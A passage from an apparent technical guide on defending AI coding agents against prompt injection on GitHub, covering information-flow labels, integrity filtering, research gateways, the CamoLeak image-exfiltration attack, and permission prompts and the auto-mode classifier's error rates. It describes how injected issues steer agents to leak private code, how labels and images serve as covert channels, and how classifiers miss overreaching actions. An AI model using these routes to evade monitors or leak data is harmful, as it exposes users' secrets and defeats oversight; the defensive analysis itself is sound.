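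Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change the agent can make, even setting a label on an issue. The rule also applies to what the agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. Ana's original agent breaks the rule even when none of the issues is malicious, because her classic token gives it access to `acme/billing`. With the narrow token for issues in `acme/site`, the agent has only properties A and C.

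The rule is meant to protect against attackers, and Meta states that it doesn't cover agents' mistakes. A session with B and C but no untrusted text can still leak data by mistake, as the agents in MCPHunt did. A session with A and C has no access to secrets, but a stranger could still get the agent to mislabel every issue in the tracker.

### Splitting the double-charge task

Finding out why Acme charged a customer twice takes all three properties, so Acme has to divide the work. The hard part is what passes between the two sessions. If the first one hands over the customer's text, the second has read untrusted content. If the second hands back a written explanation, the first can publish private material. Acme could restrict both handovers like this:

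1. The first session reads issue 14 with a token for issues in `acme/site`. It fills in a form with an invoice number, a date and one of five kinds of complaint.
2. An ordinary program checks the form, so that the invoice number, for instance, can contain only digits.
3. The second session starts with an empty context and a token for reading `acme/billing`. It receives a question that Acme wrote in advance, with the values from the form filled in.
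4. The second session picks one of eight prepared findings, such as "the system retried a payment after a timeout".
5. The program posts the public reply that Acme has written for that finding.

A stranger can't fit an instruction into an invoice number. In the other direction, a choice among eight findings reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the billing code, whereas a free-text reply could contain a whole password. An attacker who opens more issues gets more bits, but Acme has still written all the replies.

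The form also discards most of what makes an agent useful. The customer may have described exactly what happened on the screen, but the second session never receives that description. If the cause isn't among the eight findings, the case goes to Ana. Somebody has to write the questions, findings and replies, which is worthwhile for a complaint that arrives every week but not for one that arrives once. The two sessions must not share a folder or a saved memory, since text could pass through either one and bypass the form.

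Meta describes a simpler variant, in which a session changes its properties once and can't change back. Ana's agent could start with A and C, read the issue and ask the customer a question in public. It would then permanently lose the ability to post, gain access to `acme/billing` and report only to Ana. The agent would keep its whole context, including the stranger's text, so an injection could still distort the report. Ana would also have to write the public reply herself.

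### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Information flow control replaces the three yes-or-no properties with labels on the data. GitHub Next bases Agentic Workflows on a version called decentralised information flow control (DIFC), in which every agent and every piece of data has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which restricted sources the data came from, and the integrity label records how much its author is trusted.

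Let Sₐ and Iₐ be the agent's secrecy and integrity labels, and Sᵣ and Iᵣ those of the resource it wants to use. GitHub Next's two rules are then:

- The agent may **read** a resource if Sᵣ ⊆ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊇ Iₐ.
- The agent may **write** to a resource if Sᵣ ⊇ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊆ Iₐ.

For secrecy, an agent can read only material it is cleared for, and can write only to places at least as restricted as everything it is cleared for. For integrity, it can't read anything below its minimum trust level, or write to a place that requires more trust than it has.

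For Ana's repositories, let *b* be the secrecy tag for `acme/billing`. Public material has the empty secrecy label, ∅. Integrity labels use four cumulative tags. A stranger's text has {1}, a past contributor's text has {1, 2}, a collaborator's has {1, 2, 3} and code on the main branch has {1, 2, 3, 4}. Anyone may comment on an issue, so text posted as a comment needs only {1}.

The agent has to read a stranger's issue, so its integrity label has to be {1}. All three steps of the double-charge task then pass the integrity half of the rules, and the result depends on secrecy:

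| Step | Agent cleared for billing, Sₐ = {b} | Agent not cleared, Sₐ = ∅ |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 14, Sᵣ = ∅ | ∅ ⊆ {b}, allowed | ∅ ⊆ ∅, allowed |
| Read the billing code, Sᵣ = {b} | {b} ⊆ {b}, allowed | {b} ⊆ ∅ is false, denied |
| Comment on issue 14, Sᵣ = ∅ | ∅ ⊇ {b} is false, denied | ∅ ⊇ ∅, allowed |

No choice of Sₐ permits both the private read and the public comment. The integrity half also stops the agent from putting a change directly on the main branch, because the write rule would require {1, 2, 3, 4} ⊆ {1}, which is false. An agent that reads strangers' text therefore can't write trusted code. If Ana raised the agent's minimum to {1, 2, 3}, the agent could propose changes with a collaborator's standing, but it could no longer read issue 14.

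GitHub splits the work of applying these rules between two components. A guard is a program that contains the GitHub-specific logic and attaches the tags, for example by looking up whether the author of a comment is a collaborator. The reference monitor only compares sets of tags, without interpreting them. To cover another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub has to write a new guard but can leave the monitor unchanged. As with the translations in AC4A, a wrong tag from the guard produces a wrong decision.

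### Labels that grow

Fixed labels are hard on an agent that turns out not to need its clearance. In the first column of the table, the agent can't comment in public even if it never opens the billing code. An alternative is to start with an empty secrecy label and update both labels after each read:

`Sₐ ← Sₐ ∪ Sᵣ`

`Iₐ ← Iₐ ∩ Iᵣ`

The secrecy label can only grow and the integrity label can only shrink. A separate upper limit still determines which repositories the agent may open at all. In the double-charge task, the labels develop like this:

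| Step | Secrecy label afterwards | Integrity label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∅ | {1, 2, 3, 4} | |
| Read issue 14 | ∅ | {1} | Allowed |
| Label issue 14 as a bug | ∅ | {1} | Allowed |
| Read the billing code | {b} | {1} | Allowed |
| Comment on issue 14 | {b} | {1} | Denied |

The agent can now do its public work first, which a fixed label of {b} would have prevented. But the order of the steps matters, because a single read can block all the public work that follows. Suppose the agent is working through fifty issues and opens the billing code during the third. It can't comment on the other forty-seven, even though none of them involves billing. The monitor refuses even "Thanks, we are looking into this", because the label applies to the whole session regardless of what a comment contains.

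A model's output can depend on anything in its context, and no one can reliably work out which passage a sentence came from. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* therefore recommends labelling derived data conservatively. It also suggests using a list of the people who may read the data as a finer secrecy label than "private".

Acme can limit the damage by starting a new session for each issue. For the issue that does need billing code, someone with the right to publish has to remove the tag from a particular text. Security engineers call this declassification. In practice, Ana reads the draft reply and approves it. She still has to make this decision herself, but the labels reduce the number of such decisions from fifty to one.

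### Lockdown mode

GitHub's products do more to protect integrity than secrecy. The older integrity control is lockdown mode in GitHub's MCP server. GitHub says that when this mode is on, the server returns issues, comments and other items from public repositories only if they were written by users with push access, meaning people who may change the code. Private repositories are unaffected. Lockdown mode would have filtered out the planted issue in the Invariant Labs demonstration if the issue came from an outside account.

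Lockdown doesn't suit Ana's task. GitHub lists the kinds of workflow that can safely switch it off if they include appropriate controls, and the first is sorting issues from all users. The others include planning, detecting spam and answering commands in comments. The list therefore covers much of what people want an agent to do in a public issue tracker.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested the mode on GitHub's own public repository for the MCP server, where the tester was not a collaborator. The tester requested two issues, one written by an outsider and one by someone who should have had push access. Both requests returned an error instead of the issue's text. The server checks the permissions of an issue's author before showing the issue, and GitHub rejected that check because the tester wasn't a collaborator.

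This is a safer way to fail than that of the server's scope filtering, which shows all the tools if its lookup fails. But failing this way means Ana can use lockdown for `acme/site` but not when her agent looks up a bug in an open-source library that Acme depends on. She may need the protection more in the second case, since she knows few of the people who write there.

Agentic Workflows used to switch lockdown on automatically. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March, version 0.60.0 replaced automatic lockdown with minimum integrity levels.

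### Integrity filtering

Instead of asking only whether an author has push access, integrity filtering puts each item on one of five levels. Ana sets a minimum, and the gateway between the agent and GitHub removes everything below it before the model receives the result. The levels, from GitHub's reference page, are:

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and everything on the default branch, whoever wrote it |
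| `approved` | Items from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; recognised bots |
| `unapproved` | Items from past contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including items from users with no connection to the repository |
| `blocked` | Items from users whom the administrator has blocked |

The first four can serve as a minimum. Blocked items never reach the agent, even with a minimum of `none`. Workflows in public repositories default to a minimum of `approved`, while those in private and internal repositories have no filter by default.

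Most of Acme's customers have never contributed code to `acme/site`, so their bug reports have the level `none`. GitHub recommends `unapproved` for sorting issues, and its maintenance example uses that level for Repo Assist, an agent that is meant to see all incoming content. But by GitHub's definitions, `unapproved` hides reports written by users with no previous connection to the project. To let the agent see those reports, Ana would have to choose `none`, which turns the protection off except against blocked users.

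GitHub ran into the same problem with its own agents, which couldn't do their job even though the filter was working correctly. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counts 265 events on 1 April in which the filter removed something in GitHub's workflows, up from 174 the day before. Over half of the reported events came from a workflow for sorting new issues, and another 18% from a second sorting agent. Both tried to process reports from the community, failed, and tried again on the next scheduled run. Two issues appeared in nearly every run of the main sorting workflows.

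#### Exceptions

Maintainers can move single items or authors up and down. GitHub applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. If the author is a blocked user, the item is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it drops to `none`.
3. If the author is a trusted user, the item rises to at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise it stays where it was.

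Emoji reactions can also change an item's level if administrators switch the feature on. With the default settings, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to `none`. If an item has both, the disapproval overrides the approval, according to GitHub Next.

Approval labels let Ana read a customer's report before releasing it to an agent, so an agent that changes code can keep a strict minimum integrity level. But if an agent can set these labels, an attacker can use it to get around the filter. GitHub Next's example treats the labels `agent-approved` and `triaged` as approval. If Acme copies this and lets its sorting agent set `triaged`, a stranger who hijacks that agent can make it label his own issue. The label raises the issue to `approved`, and the agent that changes code will then read it.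 The write rule forbids this, because an agent with integrity {1} would be writing something that counts as {1, 2, 3}. Acme has to reserve such labels for people, for instance by excluding them from the labels that safe outputs will accept.

An approval also applies to an item, not to the wording it had when it was approved. GitHub's published rules don't cover what happens when an author edits an issue after Ana has approved it. If the label still counts after an edit, the stranger can get a harmless report approved and then add the instructions.

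Two of the default levels are also questionable. Everything in a private repository counts as `approved`, including any customers' emails that Acme's support staff paste into issues in `acme/billing`. GitHub Next also acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a collaborator's account, everything written from it counts as `approved`.

#### Text that arrives by another route

A workflow can fetch material with GitHub's command-line program before the agent starts. When Ana has set a minimum, GitHub filters those requests too, but this early filter applies only the minimum and the list of repositories, not the labels or the lists of blocked and trusted users. If Ana relies on a minimum of `none` plus a list of blocked users, a set-up step can still fetch a blocked user's issue and place it in a file for the agent.

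Untrusted data can also pass between runs through an agent's saved memory. One run might read a stranger's issue and save notes, which a later run loads even though it should read only trusted code. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 30 March describes a change that keeps the memory of each level in its own Git branch. For example, an `unapproved` run can no longer read what a `merged` run has saved. The read rule would have allowed that, since trusted notes are safe for anyone to read. Separate branches should also block the dangerous case, where a `merged` run reads notes saved by an `unapproved` run.

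### Does GitHub enforce secrecy?

Integrity filtering controls what enters the agent's context. It does not stop the agent from publishing a private file it is allowed to read, whether because of a prompt injection or by mistake. GitHub Next wrote in its account of integrity filtering that the system labels and tracks data from private repositories but does "not yet prevent leaks to unauthorized destinations".

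GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026) describes the gateway as of April, when parts of this mechanism already existed. The gateway required every server that received output to have a list of the secrecy tags it accepted. If a workflow could read only `acme/site`, the list for safe outputs contained that repository's tag. Under the default setting, `all`, the list accepted everything, so the check had no effect unless the workflow's author had named the repositories.

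This appears to have changed in July 2026. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request that GitHub merged on 12 July, adds a setting named `private-to-public-flows`, with which a workflow can opt out of protections against moving private data to public places. There would be no need for an opt-out unless the protections applied by default. The pull request names two:

- One overrides the workflow's repository setting while it runs and, to judge by its name (`forcePublicRepos`), restricts the agent to public repositories.
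- The other checks the visibility of the destination before the gateway passes on a write.

A workflow can switch both protections off with the value `allow`. The compiler rejects that value in its default strict mode, so an author who wants the old behaviour also has to turn strict mode off. An author can instead list particular servers, which exempts those servers from the second protection only.

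GitHub made the change six days after Noma disclosed GitLost, though the pull request's description doesn't mention the attack. If the first protection works as its name suggests, it would have stopped the agent in GitLost from reading the private repository. So the statement that GitHub tracks secrecy without enforcing it seems out of date for flows from private to public. It is less certain how completely the gateway enforces the new rule, because the pull request adds only the exception and takes the rule itself from version 1.15.0 of the gateway's specification. Workflows that run an older gateway may not have the rule.

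A rule that only checks whether a repository is public or private also misses some leaks. `acme/payroll` and `acme/billing` are both private, but Ana may read only `acme/billing`. If an agent copies salaries from `acme/payroll` into an issue in `acme/billing`, Ana and her colleagues can read them, even though no private data has become public. To prevent this, each repository needs its own tag, as in the gateway's lists of accepted tags, and the rule's author must name the repositories.

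The new default should refuse the double-charge task. Acme would have to opt out for the workflow that answers such reports, and would then be as exposed as before on the task where exposure matters most.

#### Outside Agentic Workflows

Ana's agent on her laptop doesn't pass through this gateway. GitHub's MCP server can label its results. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the labels are `public` or `private` for confidentiality and `trusted` or `untrusted` for integrity, and a separate service enforces them. A label on the billing code therefore protects it only if Ana's agent program, or something between the program and the server, acts on the label.

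### Three systems that act on labels

Researchers have built several systems that could fill that place. They differ mainly in what they attach the labels to.

#### SAMOS: a label for the session

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a gateway called SAMOS that sits between the agent program and its MCP servers. The developer or administrator annotates each tool with two confidentiality levels, each high or low, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. Optional annotations describe what else a tool needs, such as network access or particular folders. A policy could use these to let confidential data flow to a less confidential tool only if that tool can't reach the network.

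A SAMOS session starts at the low level. The test case is the Invariant Labs attack, in which an issue planted in a public repository leads the agent to open a private one. When the agent calls `list_issues` on the public repository, SAMOS marks the session as low. The private repository is high, so SAMOS blocks the agent's call to open it.

This blocks the attack earlier than the rules above would. With growing labels, the agent could have read the private file and would have failed only when it tried to publish. SAMOS refuses the private read because the session has already accessed something public. In effect, it treats public content as untrusted, which is often right on a code hosting platform. But an agent that had read Acme's own public documentation would then be unable to open the billing code for Ana, even though no stranger wrote any of that documentation. For tasks that need both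 levels, Ntousakis suggests a second agent in a separate low session, which brings back the handover problem.

It is also less clear what happens when the agent reads private data before public data. Ntousakis writes that each later call updates the session "with the new confidentiality level". If a public read could lower the level, the agent could read the billing code, then the issue, and then publish. A safe version has to keep the highest level reached, and the case study doesn't test this.

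Labelling tools instead of data makes the system simple to set up but works poorly for GitHub, because `get_file_contents` reads both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of each result or having the developer split it into one tool for public files and one for private files. GitHub's new labels supply more or less what the first option needs.

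Ntousakis reports that SAMOS blocks the attack and preserves the server's original functions, but the evidence comes from only one attack. Ntousakis provides no benchmark and no count of the ordinary tasks that SAMOS would interrupt. SAMOS also relies on the tools being trustworthy and on someone having annotated them by hand. IBM Research describes manual labels as typical of such systems.

#### FIDES: labels on each piece of content

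FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, labels all content, and the labels follow the content automatically through tool calls. Microsoft now includes it in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Integrity is labelled trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is labelled public, private or tied to a user's identity. The system checks its policy before a sensitive tool runs.

It differs from SAMOS mainly in that it can keep a tool's result out of the planning model's context. Ntousakis describes this as committing tool outputs to memory selectively and auditing results so that they have a fixed structure. For Ana, the program could hold the text of issue 14 outside the context and extract only an invoice number, so the planner would receive the number but none of the stranger's text. This works like the form in the split task, but within a single session. As with the form, it helps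 when a short, structured answer is enough, but loses needed detail when the task requires more.

#### CaMeL: labels on each value in a program

CaMeL takes this approach furthest. It runs the agent's plan as a program in its own Python interpreter and applies security rules to the data as the program handles it. If Ana's agent reads the billing code into one variable and writes a thank-you message in another, the interpreter can detect that the message doesn't depend on the code and let it through, whereas a session label would have blocked it. An explanation of the double charge derived from the billing code does depend on that code, so it needs Ana's approval under CaMeL as well.

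Tracking data this precisely is slower, by a factor of almost thirteen in the ToolFence tests. Those tests used particular models and tasks, and a faster model would reduce the running time more than the amount of tracking work.

| System | What has a label | Who can adopt it | Typical useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | The session, from annotations on tools | Anyone who can route tool calls through a gateway | Private reads after any public read |
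| FIDES | Each piece of content | Developers who build their agent with it | Tasks in which the planner needs the untrusted text itself |
| CaMeL | Each value in a program | Developers who run their agent in its interpreter | Plans that the agent can make only after reading |

When Willison wrote about the trifecta in June 2025, he regretted that designs like CaMeL did not help people who connect ready-made tools to a ready-made agent. FIDES has since become easier to obtain, but only for developers. Somebody in Ana's position could put a gateway in front of her MCP servers today, but would have to rewrite her agent to use CaMeL or FIDES.

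### CamoLeak and the forgotten output

All these systems check writes, so somebody has to decide what counts as a write. CamoLeak, an attack that the security company Legit Security published in October 2025, used an output that few people would have counted as one. It targeted Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for asking questions about code. The assistant replied only to its user, and the attack didn't need it to post a comment or open a pull request.

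The attacker hid instructions in a pull request. When the user asked Copilot about that pull request, Copilot read private material with the user's permissions and included images in its answer. The user's browser fetched the images, and the pattern of requests revealed the private text to the attacker. As a partial safeguard, GitHub routes outside images through its own proxy and accepts only addresses it has signed, but the attacker had collected enough signed addresses beforehand. GitHub then disabled images in Copilot Chat.

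Under the write rule, fetching an image from outside is a write to a public place. An agent with Sₐ = {b} would need ∅ ⊇ {b}, which is false, so the monitor would refuse. But a monitor applies the rule only to the calls it receives. Here the assistant produced text, and a browser turned that text into requests that no monitor checked. A designer applying the Rule of Two could also have described the assistant as having A and B without C, because it only talked to its user.

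Many outputs of an agent on a code hosting platform can carry information, including a branch name, a search query sent to another service, the choice of a package to download and a link in a report. GitHub's firewall and safe outputs close many of these routes for Agentic Workflows, but its security design leaves side channels and covert channels out of scope. These channels carry information through effects not intended for communication, such as how long an operation takes.

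An agent can leak private data even through labels. If Ana's agent can give each of fifty public issues one of sixteen labels, its choices can encode up to 50 × log₂ 16 = 200 bits, enough for a 25-character password. A monitor that counts labelling as a write would block this once the agent had read the billing code, but it would also stop the agent from sorting issues.

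## Asking the user, or a second model, for permission

In several of the designs above, Ana has to decide whether to allow an action. A monitor can return "ask", and text derived from the billing code can become public only after she approves it. Her answer is also an authorisation check, and unlike GitHub, she knows what she wanted the agent to do. But she has to judge each call from a short prompt, often while busy with something else, and one answer may cover thousands of later calls. Anthropic and GitHub now offer a second model that answers most of these prompts for her.

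### What the prompt shows and what the answer covers

With an approval prompt, the agent program holds back a call and asks the user whether to run it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports that Claude Code needed approval to run shell commands, edit files and read files outside the starting folder. GitHub's cloud agent asks before each write unless someone switches on its autopilot mode, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*.

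Prompts tend to show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and counted uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A prompt to read a file in `acme/billing` is clearer, but Ana can't see from it that a stranger's text led to the request.

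The answers on offer differ in how far ahead they reach:

| Ana's answer | Calls it covers | What she hasn't seen when she answers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | This one | What the command will do when it runs |
| Allow for the session | Further calls until the session ends | Their arguments, and what the agent reads in between |
| Don't ask again | Matching calls in later sessions too | The tasks those sessions will have |
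| Approve the plan | The steps that carry it out | The actual calls |

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), remembering a user's "always allow" choice is the most common way products reduce interruptions. The paper rates it worst for long-term security, since every click adds to what the agent may do.

In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule in the project folder, in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. Anthropic provides similar files for all of a user's projects and for settings that a team shares. Permission rules from the different files add up, whereas for other settings one file overrides another. Ana's local file could look like this, following a sample in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*:

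```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=example psql -h db.acme.example billing)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `npm test` rule matches any command that starts with those words. The other rule matches one exact command, which includes the password to Acme's billing database.

### Reasonable answers that add up to a leak

In the double-charge task, suppose a stranger has added a comment to issue 14 asking for a configuration value "to help with diagnosis". If the agent program asks about every call, Ana gets these prompts:

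| Prompt | Why she would allow it |
|---|---|
| Read issue 14 and its comments | The customer's report is there |
| Read `charge.py` in `acme/billing` | The fault is probably there |
| Post this reply on issue 14 | The customer is waiting |

Each call is part of the task. Ana can catch the leak only at the last prompt, and only if she reads the reply closely enough to recognise a value from a file she may not have opened.

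Standing approvals remove even that chance. Suppose Ana chooses "don't ask again" for `get_file_contents` on Monday, while the agent is fixing a bug in `acme/billing`. On Tuesday, after the third label, she does the same for `issue_write`. Each choice is sensible for the work in front of her, but together they let a stranger's instructions make the agent fetch the billing code and post it in a public issue without prompting her. As in GitLost, the agent can move data from any permitted source to any permitted destination, even though Ana was never asked about the combination.

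*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a system called ConLeash that offers standing approvals with a boundary, such as a particular folder. In a study with 16 participants, people chose the bounded "always allow" in 46.3% of cases, 3.5 times as often as they chose the unbounded version in an ordinary interface. The researchers count this as a gain in security because every such approval had a limit. That seems right for most tools, but it wouldn't have helped Ana much, because the natural boundary for Monday's approval is `acme/billing`, which is what she needs to protect on Tuesday.

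### How carefully people read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these figures alone don't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which shows that they do refuse some kinds of request.

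Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Sixty-two percent had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips all prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In the ConLeash study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Interviews and surveys can't establish why someone approved a particular prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

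The most direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own code may well refuse more often. This limitation casts less doubt on the decline during a session.

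An attacker who controls the agent can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending permission prompts until one is approved. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this always worked against one type of approver when the number of prompts was unlimited. With limits, it still worked 45 to 60% of the time under most of the designs tested.

### Passwords in the saved approvals

The file that stores Ana's approvals can itself cause a leak. It is the settings file in which Apiiro found secrets on GitHub in November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives these counts:

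| What Apiiro counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Public copies of `settings.local.json` | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories |
| Copies with at least one real secret | 1,122 |
| Distinct secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Distinct secrets after adding older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

About 1.1% of the files held a secret. The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

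GitGuardian, another security company, did test the credentials it found. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that the company counted 31,088 distinct credentials uploaded between January 2025 and early November 2026, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when it detected them. Its total is much higher partly because it includes files that people have since deleted. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

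The problem also affects published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 46,500 npm packages. Of these, 428 contained the approvals file, and 33 of those files contained live credentials.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that developers must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the ones it creates. GitGuardian disputes this because, in about 3,000 cases it reviewed, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes.

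Secret scanners catch only some of these files. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, and both missed 215. According to Cybernews, scanners look for recognisable key formats, so they can miss a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=`, which looks like any other word. An administrator can instead block the file by name. GitLab's paid versions can reject any upload that adds it, but GitLab notes that the rule doesn't check changes to a copy that Git already tracks.

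Apiiro recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands, which conflicts with least privilege. Replacing Ana's exact rule with a pattern such as `psql *` would keep the database password out of the saved rule, but it would let the agent run any database command without asking, instead of only one. Apiiro also suggests keeping the password in an environment variable, which avoids this trade-off because the saved command then contains only the variable's name.

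### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, replacing most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each proposed action may go ahead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked in November, lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

A call first passes through ordinary rules. As Anthropic described the system in March, a built-in list lets the agent read and search files, and edits inside the project folder are also allowed because version control can undo them. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP servers. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside standing approvals that are broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python script.

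The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including earlier ones. Anthropic removes all the agent's explanations of its actions so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they could contain hostile text. A separate scanner checks those results and adds a warning to the agent's context if something looks like a prompt injection.

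The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it then reasons through the case and may overturn the block. Its instructions contain some exceptions and more than twenty default block rules, which cover actions such as sending internal data outside. They also require it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user asks for it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

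On Tuesday, when Ana has asked only for labels, the classifier would receive her request and a call for a file in `acme/billing`. It could refuse the call without reading issue 14, because Ana didn't ask for billing code. GitHub's check can't distinguish calls that fit her request from calls that don't. However, if the agent found Ana's copy of `acme/billing` on her laptop, the built-in list would let it read the file, and the classifier would have to catch the later attempt to publish it.

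The double-charge task is harder because Ana did ask for the billing code and a public reply, and the classifier can read the draft reply but not the file it came from. The classifier may recognise a password by its appearance, but it can't compare a sentence about Acme's pricing rules with the original file. By August, Anthropic had added a check on whether the destination of a Git push or pull request is public, private or trusted. Anthropic's description of the check doesn't mention issue comments.

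### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier. A false approval is a dangerous action it lets through, and a false refusal is a harmless action it blocks.

| Test | Cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% false refusals |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% false approvals |
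| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% false approvals |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% false approvals |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Not given | 12% false approvals, then 7% after improvements |

The reasoning stage keeps the rate of false refusals low. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, but it missed fewer dangerous ones than the two stages did together (6.6% of the real actions and 1.8% of the artificial ones). Anthropic accepted more false approvals in exchange for fewer interruptions.

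The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These are also the cases most like an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic found that the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to have the branch's history overwritten.

In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked only six that it let through. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

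The injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides even less evidence about the classifier. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that automatic review helps. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

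### Copilot's version, and what an organisation can set

GitHub made a similar feature, assisted permissions, generally available on 26 October 2026 in Copilot's command-line program, the Copilot app and the editor Visual Studio Code. According to GitHub (2026), a language model evaluates each request to run a command, access a file path or open a web address. Requests it classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. GitHub doesn't appear to have published error rates.

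Ana would therefore still be asked about doubtful cases immediately, whereas Claude Code usually blocks them and lets the agent try another way. Fewer prompts could make her more attentive, but *Approve What, Exactly?* found, using an assumed model of fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. If the model wrongly classifies the public reply as safe, Ana won't be asked about it, however attentive she is.

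Organisations can restrict both products:

- **Claude Code:** administrators can fix the starting mode with `defaultMode` in the managed settings, or turn auto mode off with `disableAutoMode`. They can also add hard denies, which are actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. Settings installed on employees' machines don't reach Claude Code's cloud sessions, for which Anthropic requires settings managed from its server.
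- **Copilot:** according to Thomas, a French technology writer, companies can set the default mode, forbid "Allow All" while keeping assisted permissions, or switch assisted permissions off. If the chosen mode is unavailable or forbidden, the session returns to manual approval.

### A classifier compared with a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and an administrator can read it to find out what it will block. If Acme's monitor denies every call that names `acme/billing`, rewording issue 14 won't change the result. A classifier offers only a probability. If each attempt to send data out had an independent 5.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be:

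`1 − (1 − 0.057)ⁿ`

That gives 16% for three attempts and 69% for twenty, the two limits at which Claude Code returns to manual approval. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version will often block the next, so the numbers are only illustrative. Hard denies are uncertain too, because Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a hard-denied action, but the classifier first has to recognise it.

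On the other hand, fixed rules can't express many of the restrictions people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security instructions developers had written for Claude Code with the permission rules available. Built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions by an automated estimate, and human annotators' labels suggested that this was too high. "Never commit secrets", for instance, depends on the content of a file, which permission patterns don't inspect. A classifier can at least attempt to apply such an instruction.

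Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that most users would not otherwise review actions carefully. Many click through prompts or turn them off, and Anthropic considers a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions a large improvement over that. Cherny adds that users no longer have to maintain "finicky allow/deny lists". Anthropic concedes that someone who examines every action may lose protection by switching, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

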